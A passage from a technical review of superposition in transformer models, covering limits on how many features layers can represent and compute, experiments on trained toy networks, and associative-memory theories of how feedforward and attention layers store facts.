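| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8 quadrillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 122 billion |

There is little reason to trust the absolute numbers. The two 70B models have the same width, yet their estimates differ by a factor of almost 200 million because the formula is exponential in ε². Guha acknowledges this sensitivity and recommends using the estimates only to compare models. The estimates also depend on which formula is used. The simpler one gives 2.2 billion directions for Llama 2 7B, 54 times as many as the other, although both fit the test data well. The tests used at most 32,000 vectors, so the estimates are extrapolations.

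The formula and the measurement also define ε differently. In the formula, no pair may overlap by more than ε, but the measured ε is two standard deviations above the mean overlap, so some pairs exceed it. By this measure, the trained embeddings in Llama 2 7B overlap more than random directions do. The model has 32,000 tokens, and the overlaps between 32,000 random directions of the same width would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. Their threshold would therefore be about 0.031, roughly half the measured 0.065. Trained embeddings also overlap more than random directions in all 31 models in the low group. Guha instead concludes that trained embeddings are packed far more efficiently than random directions, because a formula for random directions allows only 277 in Llama 2 7B. The random threshold also falls as width increases, which may explain some of the decline in ε that Guha found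 in wider models.

The measurements show that the token embeddings of most of the larger models are close to perpendicular. As Guha notes, the idea that features have similar overlaps is a hypothesis. A count of directions also does not establish that a later layer can read several active features together.

The number of features a network uses can differ from the number that would fit. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number in use with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features out of a large set. They calculated each feature's share of the total activation and converted the shares into an effective number of features. Ten equally active features count as ten, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activation, they count as little more than one.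 In toy models, the estimate correlated strongly (0.94) with the known amount of superposition. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the effective number of features per neuron was highest in the early feedforward layers. The method counts only the features that the autoencoder finds, so its results depend on how well the autoencoder works.

Garg and colleagues point out that a feedforward layer takes only as many linear readings of the residual stream as it has neurons. With a width of 4,096 and the usual ratio of four neurons per dimension, a layer has 16,384 neurons. Even if the residual stream holds millions of readable features, the layer cannot read each one separately, so to process a million of them, it needs neurons that each respond to many features.

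## How many features a layer can compute

Neurons that each respond to many features can also compute many new ones. Most theoretical work on this uses a simple task, the logical AND. The inputs are features that are either on (1) or off (0), and each output should be on only when two particular inputs are both on. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, could be the AND of "Golden Gate" and "bridge".

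One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. But a thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons. Since few inputs are on at once, few of the ANDs are too, so the ANDs can share neurons.

Below, *r* is the number of input features and *n* is the number of output features. Most of the theory uses networks whose layers all have the same number of neurons, so *d* stands for both the width and the number of hidden neurons.

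### The counting limit

Adler and Shavit derived their limit on computed features by counting the tasks that a network might have to perform. A task is an ordered list of *n* pairs of inputs, and each output must be the AND of the pair at the same position in the list. Four inputs form six pairs, so for two outputs there are 6 × 5 = 30 possible lists.

Each list needs its own setting of the weights. Suppose two lists differ in their second pair. If only the two inputs in the first list's second pair are on, the second output should be on for the first list and off for the other. A network with the same weights for both lists would give the same output, so it would be wrong for one of them. Thirty lists therefore need at least 30 settings of the weights, and distinguishing 30 settings takes five bits.

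For *n* outputs there are at least *n*! lists (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), because a single set of *n* pairs can be ordered in *n*! ways. The base-2 logarithm of *n*! is about *n*(log₂ *n* − 1.44), so the number of bits must grow at least as fast as *n* log *n*.

A matrix between two layers of *d* neurons has *d*² weights. If the network has a fixed number of such matrices and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the total number of bits grows with *d*². The number of features it can compute is then at most

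*n* = O(*d*²/log *d*).

For *d* = 4,096, *d*² is about 16.8 million and log₂ *d* is 12, so the limit is roughly 1.4 million features with all constants set to one. This estimate is rough, and solving *n* log₂ *n* = *d*² directly gives about 850,000. At 16 bits per weight, the 134 million weights of a plain feedforward layer of this width hold 2.1 billion bits, which could specify at most about 86 million ANDs even if training could use every bit.

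Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 raises the limit on how many features a layer can compute from 1.4 million to 5.2 million, a factor of 3.7, but it squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions available for representing features.

Adler and Shavit proved the same limit for a network that only has to output its inputs in a different order. Its weights have to specify one of *n*! possible orders. Most of the bits a layer needs record which inputs belong to which output, and few specify the logic.

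The limit also holds for networks that make some mistakes. If a network may be wrong on 10% of inputs, one setting of its weights still can't serve two tasks that require different outputs on more than 20% of inputs. Adler and Shavit show that enough tasks differ this much from one another to keep the requirement at *n* log *n* bits. Shi and colleagues point out that the percentages refer only to inputs that turn on one of the listed pairs. If the test used all possible pairs and the list contained few of them, a network that always output zero would nearly always be right.

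The proof holds for any activation function and any arrangement of the layers, but it assumes that the outputs have a fixed order. If any order is acceptable and some errors are allowed, Adler and Shavit can show only that the number of bits grows at least in proportion to *n*. Trained models may be closer to this case, since later layers can adapt to wherever the earlier ones put their outputs. A network built for one particular task can still be much smaller.

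### All pairs at once

The counting argument gives a maximum but no way of reaching it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how one layer can use shared neurons to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with a weight of 1 and has an offset of −1, so it is active whenever at least two of its inputs are on. The AND of a particular pair can be read by averaging the activations of the neurons that connect to both inputs.

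Suppose a layer has 100,000 neurons, each with a 2% chance of connecting to any given input. About 40 neurons then connect to both "Golden Gate" and "bridge". If both features are on, each of these neurons has a value of at least 2 − 1 = 1, so their average is at least 1. If "Golden Gate" is on with two unrelated features but "bridge" is off, each of the 40 neurons is active only if it also connects to one of the unrelated features. About 4% of them do, so the average is about 0.04. If both are off and three unrelated features are on, the average is typically about 0.001. With a thousand inputs, there are about five times as many pairs of inputs as neurons in this layer.

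These are averages, but the theorem has to cover the worst pair and the worst combination of active features. For a fixed number of active features, Hänni and colleagues prove that on the order of log⁸ *r*/ε² neurons are enough to keep every reading within ε of its true value. With constants set to one and ε = 0.5, the bound for a million inputs is about 100 billion neurons, a fifth of the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair. With ε = 0.1, it is 2.5 trillion, five times as many as one per pair. The theorem shows that sharing neurons takes fewer of them once there are enough inputs, but it guarantees little at the sizes of real layers.

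So far each input has had its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer must also read them, and the required width rises to about √*r*, up to logarithmic factors. By this estimate, a layer of width *d* could take in about *d*² input features and compute about *d*⁴/2 ANDs, far more than the counting limit allows.

The two results are compatible because this network always computes the same complete set of ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. A later layer that uses only some of them still needs weights that select the right neurons for each one.

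The input features must also be readable to within a fixed error. Hänni and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for the features to be linearly separable, meaning that a linear reading is always higher when a feature is on than when it is off. The gap between the on and off readings can be arbitrarily small, and for some pairs of linearly separable features, no feedforward layer can make their AND linearly separable.

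### Channels for chosen outputs

Adler and Shavit gave a construction for the harder task, in which the network must compute any chosen list of ANDs and leave the results in superposition for the next layer. They assign each output a random set of neurons, which they call its output channel. The weights send both of the output's inputs, a and b, to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1).

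In a small example, the AND of inputs 3 and 6 might have neurons 4 and 10 as its channel. Both neurons output 1 if both inputs are on, and 0 if only one is. The next step reads the AND by averaging over its channel. Another AND's channel might also include neuron 10, but two channels that are large enough rarely share more than a small part of their neurons, so each AND adds little to the reading of another. In the full construction, channel size grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

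The inputs arrive in the same form, each as a set of active neurons. To send them to their channels, one matrix reads the *r* inputs from *d* neurons and another writes them to the *d* neurons of the next layer. Both steps are linear, so the designer can multiply the two matrices in advance into a single *d* × *d* matrix, and the network doesn't need a layer with *r* neurons.

The drawback of this shortcut is that no ReLU sits between reading and writing to remove small errors. It is easiest to see the effect in the task of reordering *n* features. When one feature is on, each of the others has a false reading of about log *n*/*d* on average, because that is the chance that a given neuron belongs to a given feature's set. By the same calculation, about *n* log *n*/*d* features write to each neuron. The noise at a neuron is the product of the two:

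noise ≈ *n* log² *n*/*d*².

A few further ReLU steps can remove this noise completely if it stays below about 1/4. Apart from logarithms, the noise is proportional to *n*/*d*², and keeping it below that threshold requires *d* to grow as √*n* log *n*. The construction therefore follows nearly the same square law as the counting limit.

With constants set to one, a width of 4,096 is enough for 65,536 features, since √65,536 = 256, log₂ 65,536 = 16 and 256 × 16 = 4,096. That is 16 features per neuron, and about a twentieth of the counting limit of 1.4 million features. Because the outputs are exact, the network can use them as inputs to another round of ANDs without errors building up with depth.

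An input that contributes to many outputs must be written to many channels, which increases the overlap. Adler and Shavit therefore use output channels only for inputs that contribute to at most *n*^(1/4) outputs, or 16 when *n* is 65,536. More widely used inputs get reusable codes of their own, similar to those of Hänni and colleagues. ANDs that combine the two kinds of input need a third method.

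The most restrictive assumption is that at most two inputs are on at once. Allowing *k* active inputs multiplies the number of neurons needed by a factor on the order of *k*2ᵏ log *r*. For ten active inputs, the factor is about 10,000 before the logarithm, which would eliminate any saving at the widths of current models. But some limit on *k* is unavoidable. Adler and Shavit note that without sparsity, a single layer with somewhat fewer neurons than outputs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely used assumption about how fast certain problems can be solved.

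Hänni and colleagues proposed a deep construction that works with more active features. Its layers alternate between computing and correcting errors. With this construction, a network of width *d* can emulate a sparse logical circuit of width up to about (*d*/*k*²)^1.5. For *d* = 4,096 and *k* = 2, this gives about 33,000 features per layer of the circuit, ignoring constants and logarithms. For *k* = 5 it gives about 2,100, fewer than the network has neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, the published argument for this result is only a proof sketch.

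### Many small networks in one

ANDs are a narrow kind of computation. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post on work done at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, extends the idea to small networks that can perform any task. Suppose there are *T* of them, each with *c* neurons per layer, and at most *z* are active on any one input. A large network with *d* neurons per layer has to do the work of all of them, even though *Tc* is larger than *d*. The post claimed that the number of small networks that fit grows in proportion to the large network's parameters. Some of the mathematics was wrong, and in August 2025 the post gained a note to that effect with a link to a corrected version. The corrected limit is

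*T* ≲ *d*²/(*z*²*c*²),

up to logarithmic factors. For *d* = 4,096, *c* = 4 and *z* = 5, it is about 42,000. Giving each small network its own neurons would leave room for only 4,096/4 = 1,024.

The 42,000 small networks together have about 168,000 neurons per layer, 41 times as many as the large network. But they have only about 671,000 weights per layer, 4% of the large network's 16.8 million. Superposition saves neurons here but not parameters. As the original post explains, each operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, and the weights must hold all of those bits.

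In the corrected construction, each neuron of a small network has copies on several neurons of the large one. Two small networks may share large neurons, but the copies of any two of their neurons overlap on at most one large neuron. The large network recovers a small neuron's value by averaging its copies, so a disturbance to one copy has little effect.

If the true activations have a size of about 1, the errors develop as follows:

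1. In the first layer, active small networks leak into others that share neurons with them. The typical error in an inactive network is √(*zc*/*d*), or about 0.07 in the example. The error in an active network is slightly smaller.
2. In the second layer, the inactive networks return some of this noise. Their weights are still part of the large matrix, so they carry the false values onto neurons that active networks are using. Each contribution is tiny, but there are nearly 42,000 inactive networks. Together they multiply the noise by √(*Tc*/*d*), or 6.4, and the error in an active network is √(*zTc*²/*d*²), or about 0.45.
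3. In later layers, inactive networks send in fresh noise each time. The error in an active network grows with the square root of the number of layers after the first, so by the sixth layer it is about 1, as large as the signal.

The ReLU blocks most of the noise, which would otherwise grow much faster. A neuron in the large network that serves only inactive small networks outputs zero as long as the noise is too weak to activate it. Noise gets through only at neurons that an active small network has activated. This works only if inactive small networks do not respond to weak inputs, and if each small network uses a small share of the large network's neurons.

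The original post placed each small network in a random subspace of the residual stream, so every network overlapped slightly with every other. It calculated the resulting noise correctly for one layer but not for several, where a commenter calculated that the noise would compound too much. In the corrected version, the number of small networks is still proportional to the number of parameters, but the construction needs the sparser arrangement described above.

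The figure of 42,000 is optimistic for a network this wide. The full condition for the worst case has a factor of log *T*, which reduces the limit to about 4,900. If the error can be at most half the signal, the limit falls to about 1,400, not much above the 1,024 possible with dedicated neurons. The unknown constants could move these numbers either way. But the advantage of sharing should increase with width, because the limit grows with *d*² while the number of dedicated networks grows only with *d*.

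### Katta's puzzle

The square law bears on the puzzle that Katta raised about two models of equal size, one twice as wide as the other but with a quarter of the blocks. As Kaplan and colleagues found, such changes of shape have little effect on the loss. Katta assumes that two models with equal losses and the same training data have learned the same features. If the total is 32 million, for instance, the two models compare as follows:

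| | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Width *d* | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Blocks | 32 | 8 |
| Weights in all blocks | 6.4 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Hidden neurons per layer | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Features per layer | 1 million | 4 million |
| Features per neuron | 61 | 122 |

The totals match only if the number of features per layer grows with the square of the width. But in compressed sensing theory, the number of features that fit per neuron depends only on how sparse the features are. By the formula Katta uses, a layer of any width can fit about 22 features per neuron if each feature is active 1% of the time. How often a feature is active depends on the text, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either the two models have different features or superposition is not a complete theory of how models represent features.

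This conclusion follows only if the layers are nearly full. Suppose 40 of the narrow model's million features per layer are active on a typical input, and 160 of the wide model's 4 million. By the estimate √(*k*/*m*) for random directions, interference is 0.05 in the narrow model and 0.07 in the wide one, both far below a signal of 1. If 1,000 and 4,000 features were active instead, interference would rise from 0.25 in the narrow model to 0.35 in the wide one, and the wide model would make many more errors. We cannot tell whether the puzzle describes a real conflict without knowing how many features are active in real layers.

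Katta also divides the features evenly among the layers. Because the residual stream carries forward what each layer adds, one layer's activations may include features from many earlier ones. Two models could also reach the same loss with somewhat different features.

Katta suggests that a square term in the formula for features per layer would remove the conflict, but expects this to require a completely new compression scheme. The counting limit also follows a roughly square law, but it applies to the features a layer computes, and it grows with *d*²/log *d*. At a fixed parameter count, doubling the width leaves a quarter as many layers but nearly quadruples the limit for each one, so the total changes little. If weights rather than neurons limit how many features a model learns, models with equal parameter counts should learn similar numbers of features in any reasonable shape. This would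 fit Kaplan and colleagues' result, but an upper limit is not evidence that trained models come close to it.

### Channels in trained networks

Theorists choose the weights in all these constructions, and training might never find anything similar. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looked for output channels in small networks trained in the usual way. One network, with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a single output, was trained to compute whether at least one of eight ANDs was true. Each input belonged to exactly one AND.

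The raw weights looked disordered until Adler and colleagues placed the two inputs of each AND side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive effect on the output. The two inputs had almost identical weights in every row. Inputs 3 and 11, which formed one AND, both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Inputs 9 and 13 shared neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. These sets of neurons are overlapping channels like those in Adler and Shavit's construction. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different ANDs and share only two positive neurons. If both inputs are on, a neuron with a negative effect on the output cancels the false signal.

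To recover a network's formula from its weights, Adler and colleagues ignored the signs of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the other input whose weights were most similar. When the network had enough training data to learn its formula well, this method identified nearly every pair correctly.

This is good evidence for the mechanism but not for superposition, because the network had twice as many neurons as ANDs. It could have used a separate neuron for each AND and avoided interference. Adler and colleagues suspect that training produced overlapping channels because there are far more ways to arrange them than separate ones.

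They then made the task harder to find out when the networks would fail. The networks now had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and each AND combined four inputs. At all three sizes, errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons.

Counting the positive weights explains this. In a network with 32 neurons, about 16 have a positive effect on the output, and each of those has about 16 positive incoming weights, half of its total. That gives about 256 positive weights. An AND of four inputs uses four of them on each neuron in its channel, so there is room for 64 such groups of four, or two for each of 32 ANDs. With 32 ANDs, the trained networks averaged almost exactly two groups per AND. When the average fell below about two, the networks began to make errors, and Adler and colleagues saw no sign of them switching to another method.

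Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition, since they fail once there are about as many ANDs as neurons. But in their formula, the room for patterns grows with the number of neurons times the number of inputs, which is the number of first-layer weights. The formula gives one AND per neuron for 32 inputs and would give two for 64. They also report that networks can handle many more ANDs when each has only two inputs, because the channels can then overlap more. The results are therefore consistent with a limit set by the number of weights, though they cover only tiny networks with one output.

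### The dispute over compressed computation

Shi and colleagues describe a series of studies that test more directly whether training can make a network compute more functions than it has neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network of this size that used one neuron per function could compute 50 of them perfectly but would have to ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than such a network would, and Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

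Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the network's residual connection and fixed random embedding of its inputs. Together these made each target the ReLU of one input plus a small linear mixture of all the inputs. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network trained with it. The network's weights were also concentrated in the directions that mattered most for the mixture. The network seems to have lowered its loss by approximating the mixture rather than by computing extra ReLUs. The experiments were single runs without error bars and don't fully explain the mechanism, but the disappearance of the advantage is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

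Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the clean task with different losses. With squared error, the network again computed half the functions and dropped the others. When the loss instead raised errors to a power between 2.5 and 8, the network spread the error almost evenly over all 100 functions.

The exponent determines how much one large error counts relative to many small ones. If errors are squared, an error of 1 on a single function counts as much as errors of 0.5 on four functions. If they are raised to the fourth power, it counts as much as errors of 0.5 on sixteen, so dropping functions completely becomes a poor strategy.

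In the network trained with fourth powers, each function used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. To test whether these sets of neurons computed the functions, the researchers moved one function's activation pattern onto another function's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output moved to the second function. This test makes the network the best of the trained examples here, but its outputs were inaccurate, averaging about 81% of the correct slope.

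Elhage and colleagues had already found shared neurons in a network trained to output the absolute values of sparse inputs. A separate circuit for each absolute value would take two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The trained network had fewer hidden neurons than inputs, so inputs shared neurons. When a shared neuron wrongly made an output positive, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

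Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, depending on the task, the architecture and the loss. Language models minimise −log *p*, which is neither a squared error nor a fourth power, so these experiments don't settle whether language models learn to compute in superposition. The networks of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim and of Adler and colleagues also have only one hidden layer, so they avoid the noise that inactive circuits would add in a second.

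Such computation is also difficult to find by reading a model's activations. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse inputs readable. For each neuron, the readout uses a positive weight if the two inputs affect the neuron in the same direction and a negative weight otherwise. When both inputs are on, the positively weighted neurons tend to have larger activations, so the reading rises. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons. A probe that finds an AND in a language model may therefore have found something that training did not produce and later layers do not use. To show that the model computes with the AND, researchers would have to change the activations that carry it and check that later computation changes accordingly.

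## How feedforward layers store facts

A layer can compute a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge from "Golden Gate" and "bridge", which are both in the input. The city where the bridge stands is not in the input, so the model has to get it from its weights.

### One neuron per fact

An early account, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), treats each neuron as a separate memory, with its row of W₁ as a key and its column of W₂ as a value. When the key matches the token's vector, the neuron adds its value to the stream. These keys and values are fixed weights, while those in attention are computed for each token.

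Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with a width of 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as passages about television shows or passages ending in "substitutes". To interpret the values, the researchers converted each column of W₂ into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. For one neuron in layer 15, the highest-scoring token was "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most. Such close matches were unusual. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next word of the neuron's strongest passage for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. The lowest ten layers had almost no matches.

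Other results from the same model are evidence against each fact having its own neuron. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. For at least 68% of inputs, the top token of the layer's combined output differed from every individual neuron's top token.

Storing one fact per neuron would also waste weights. At a width of 4,096, each neuron in a plain layer has 8,192 weights. If each fact is a choice among 16,384 possible answers, it contains 14 bits, but the neuron's weights can hold 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. The waste increases with width, because each neuron gains weights but still stores only one fact.

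### A sum of facts in one matrix

An associative memory spreads every fact over all the weights. Suppose there are *F* facts, and fact *j* links a key vector kⱼ to a value vector vⱼ. The product vⱼkⱼᵀ is a table of *d* × *d* numbers, each of which is one entry of the value times one entry of the key. Adding these tables together gives a single matrix:

W = Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ

Multiplying W by one of the keys gives

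Wkᵢ = (kᵢ · kᵢ) vᵢ + Σ (kⱼ · kᵢ) vⱼ,

where the sum covers every fact *j* other than *i*. If the keys have length 1, the result is the right value plus interference from every fact whose key overlaps with kᵢ. To decode the answer, the model takes the dot product of the result with each possible value and picks the highest. Matrices built this way are known as Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

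A small example has three facts and vectors of two numbers. The keys are France (1, 0), Japan (0, 1) and Egypt (−0.6, −0.8), and the values are Paris (1, 0), Tokyo (0, 1) and Cairo (−0.8, −0.6). The sum of the three products is a matrix with rows (1.48, 0.64) and (0.36, 1.48). Multiplying it by the key for France gives (1.48, 0.36), which is Paris plus some interference from Cairo. The scores are:

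| Key | Paris | Tokyo | Cairo | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.48 | 0.36 | −1.40 | 1.12 |
| Japan | 0.64 | 1.48 | −1.40 | 0.84 |
| Egypt | −1.40 | −1.40 | 1.96 | 3.36 |

All three answers are right, although only two keys can be perpendicular in two dimensions. If we add a fourth fact, with Kenya (0.8, 0.6) as the key and Nairobi (−0.6, 0.8) as the value, the memory no longer gives the right capital for France. The key for Kenya overlaps with the key for France by 0.8, so multiplying the new matrix by France gives (1, 1), and Paris and Tokyo both score 1.

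In a wide model, random keys and values overlap much less. Each overlap is typically about 1/√*d*, so another fact changes the score of a wrong answer by about 1/√*d* × 1/√*d* = 1/*d*. These changes have random signs, so *F* facts together produce an error of about √*F*/*d*. For *d* = 4,096 and a million facts, the error is typically 0.24, compared with a signal of 1. But for every key, the correct answer must score higher than a million wrong ones, and the largest of a million bell-curve errors is nearly five times the typical size, which is more than the signal. With 100,000 facts, still far more than the 4,096 that perpendicular keys would allow, the typical error falls to 0.08, and even the largest error over all pairs of keys and wrong answers should be below 1.

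In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that this kind of matrix can store a number of facts proportional to *d*², up to logarithmic factors. A single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces such a matrix, so training could plausibly find something similar. The theorem requires every key to have a different answer. If half of the facts share one answer, the overlaps of all their keys add to that answer's score, and the capacity can fall to about *d*.

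A value can combine many possible answers. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix, from earlier work by Bietti and colleagues, in which each token's value is a sum over all possible next tokens, weighted by the logarithms of their probabilities. The matrix therefore stores statistics about which tokens follow which.

### From one matrix to a feedforward layer

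A *d* × *d* matrix can store at most about *d*² facts, but a feedforward layer can store more because it can have any number of hidden neurons. Nichani and colleagues proved that a layer with *m* hidden neurons can store about *md* facts, again up to logarithmic factors. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues gave a simpler construction that removes most of those factors.

Their layer is a gated layer without the Swish function:

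FFN(x) = W₂ · (Gx ⊙ W₁x)

They fill G and W₁ with random numbers, which turn each key k into a vector of *m* hidden activations, φ(k) = Gk ⊙ W₁k. The other matrix is an associative memory that uses these hidden vectors as its keys:

W₂ = Σ vⱼφ(kⱼ)ᵀ

The interference between two facts now depends on the overlap between their hidden vectors. Averaged over the random weights and suitably scaled, this overlap equals the square of the overlap between the original keys, so an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.01. Because the layer has a finite number of neurons, *m*, the overlap also has a random error of about 1/√*m*. This error is larger than the squared overlap unless *m* is at least about *d*², which is far more neurons than real layers have.

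Garcia and colleagues measure success by the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. A layer stores a set of facts if the smallest margin, over every key and every wrong answer, is above zero. In the three-fact example, the smallest margin is 0.84. For random keys and values of length 1, they prove that with high probability

smallest margin ≥ 1 − C√(*F* log *F*/(*md*)),

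where C is a constant.

The 1 in the formula is the signal. Another fact's hidden vector overlaps with the right one by about 1/√*m*, and its value overlaps with a wrong answer by about 1/√*d*, so it contributes about 1/√(*md*). Adding *F* such contributions with random signs gives √(*F*/(*md*)). The factor of log *F* accounts for the worst combination of key and wrong answer.

The guaranteed margin is above zero when *md* is larger than C²*F* log *F*, so the number of weights, 3*md*, needs to grow only as fast as *F* log *F*. For a gated layer with *d* = 4,096 and *m* = 10,923, setting C to 1 and using natural logarithms gives about 3 million facts. That is about 270 facts per neuron and 45 weights per fact, whereas using one neuron for each fact would take 12,288 weights per fact. Doubling *d* and *m* raises the total to about 11 million facts. The true value of C could change these figures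 considerably.

No design can improve on this growth rate if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, by the same counting argument as for computed features. If each of *F* keys can have any of *F* values, there are *F*ᶠ possible sets of facts, and distinguishing them takes *F* log₂ *F* bits.

The construction does not quite reach this minimum in bits. Its weights need more precision as the layer widens, on the order of log *d* bits each, so the total bits grow as *F* log *F* log *d*. It uses the fewest possible parameters, up to a constant, but each stores slightly less than the counting argument allows.

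The title *MLPs are Hebbians* refers to a more general result. For any feedforward layer and a large enough set of inputs, W₂ equals the sum, over those inputs, of the layer's output times its hidden vector, after a correction for correlations among the hidden neurons. This identity holds whatever the layer has learned, so it is useful for analysing trained layers but is not evidence that they store facts efficiently.

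### Tests against trained layers

Garcia and colleagues tested how small a layer could be and still recall every fact in a random set. The widths ranged from 64 to 128, with up to 16,384 facts. They compared layers trained by gradient descent, the construction by Nichani and colleagues, and three versions of their own:

- The basic version has random G and W₁, as described above.
- The whitened version also corrects W₂ for correlations among the hidden neurons, which reduces the overlap between hidden vectors.
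- The fitted version chooses G and W₁ to suit the particular facts by solving two least-squares problems, then applies the same correction.

The construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the fitted version. The worst-case analysis greatly exaggerates this difference, giving a factor of log¹¹ *F*, which would be about 8 trillion for 3 million facts. The fitted version needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer.

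Garcia and colleagues proved the *F* log *F* law for the basic version, and its measured margins closely followed the predicted formula. But the whitened version gave the best results, and they credit it as the first construction to show *F* log *F* growth in practice. Trained layers still store more by a constant factor at these sizes, so the theory explains how storage grows better than it explains how training stores so much.

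### Noisy queries from attention

In a transformer, the feedforward layer receives only an approximate key, because attention's output always includes some information from irrelevant tokens. A layer with a tiny positive margin may therefore recall every fact from exact keys and still fail inside a model.

To measure this, Garcia and colleagues hid a key among meaningless tokens and trained attention to pass it on. They then added feedforward layers with 16 to 256 hidden neurons that stored 2,048 facts. As the layers grew, their margins became positive and they recalled all the facts on their own, but the whole block remained less accurate until the margin was well above zero. The noise from attention increased with the number of meaningless tokens. In a separate test, the margin shrank in proportion to the error in the key.

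The effect can be large in a more realistic task, where a model had to complete sentences about who wrote each of 16,384 books. The model had a width of 256 and a feedforward layer of 512 neurons, which gives 32 facts per neuron and 24 weights per fact. A layer trained only to give the right author the highest score recalled every fact when tested on its own, but accuracy inside the transformer was about 90%. With a layer trained to reproduce the whole value vector, the transformer named the right author 99.8% of the time.

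With enough margin, the *F* log *F* law also holds inside a transformer block, provided the noise from attention stays below a limit. Garcia and colleagues placed fixed feedforward layers in a one-block model and trained attention around them. To prevent attention from memorising the facts, they removed the residual connection around it and fixed its value and output matrices. They then replaced the feedforward layer with one that stored different facts and checked that the model recalled the new ones. In this block, the fitted version needed at most 3 times as many parameters as trained layers, and the construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 15 to 63 times as many as the fitted version. The gap between the fitted version and trained layers may be smaller than in the standalone test because the smallest trained layers that store a set of facts have little margin.

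Replacing the layer could also edit facts. After assigning new authors to 10% of the books, Garcia and colleagues trained a new feedforward layer and inserted it without adjusting the rest of the model. The edited model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines accuracy on changed facts, rephrased questions and unchanged facts, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method they tested. But the model was designed to keep its facts in one replaceable layer, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

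### Clustered embeddings

The theorem assumes that keys and values point in random directions. Real embeddings cluster, as France and Kenya did in the small example, and Guha's measurements in open models found more overlap between token embeddings than random directions would have. Garcia and colleagues extend their bound to any arrangement of keys and values:

*md* ∝ *F* log *F* · (P_key · P_val · P_align/S)²

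P_key measures how much the hidden vectors of the keys overlap compared with random ones, and P_val does the same for the values. P_align is large when facts with overlapping keys also have values that are easy to confuse. S is the signal strength. For random embeddings, all four are about 1. Because the expression is squared, doubling any one of the penalties quadruples the number of weights the layer needs.

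P_align matters because some overlaps are harmless. If the keys for France and Kenya overlap but no wrong answer is close to Nairobi, the interference has little effect on which answer the model gives. Interference does the most damage when the interfering value points towards a wrong answer and away from the right one.

Garcia and colleagues created clustering artificially by stretching all the keys and values along one direction, and every kind of layer stored less as a result. The fitted version remained within a factor of 4 to 8 of trained layers, but the basic version and the construction by Nichani and colleagues struggled to maintain *F* log *F* growth. Whitening helped more than it had with random embeddings.

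They also took real vectors from the middle of Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model. Each "fact" paired a feedforward layer's input with its output for a token of ordinary text. The whitened version followed the *F* log *F* law for 512 to 16,384 of these pairs. This is good evidence that the law holds under realistic clustering. However, the pairs are samples of the layer's behavior rather than facts about the world, and a real layer processes far more than 16,384 different inputs.

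### Storage in attention

Attention layers contain matrices too, and Nichani and colleagues show that these can also work as associative memories. In their task, a prompt contains a subject such as "France" and a relation such as "capital", hidden among irrelevant tokens. The model has one attention layer and may also have a feedforward layer. Storing facts in attention works as follows:

1. Some heads find the subject. Their value and output matrices map "France" to the sum of all answers about France, such as Paris, French and the euro.
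2. Other heads find the relation and map "capital" to the sum of all capitals, such as Paris, Tokyo and Cairo.
3. The layer adds the two sums. Paris appears in both, so it scores about 2, while the other answers score about 1.

Alternatively, the heads pass on the vectors for "France" and "capital" unchanged, and the feedforward layer uses their sum as the key for Paris. The model can recall every fact if the number of either attention or feedforward parameters grows in proportion to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors and with some conditions on the shape of the model.

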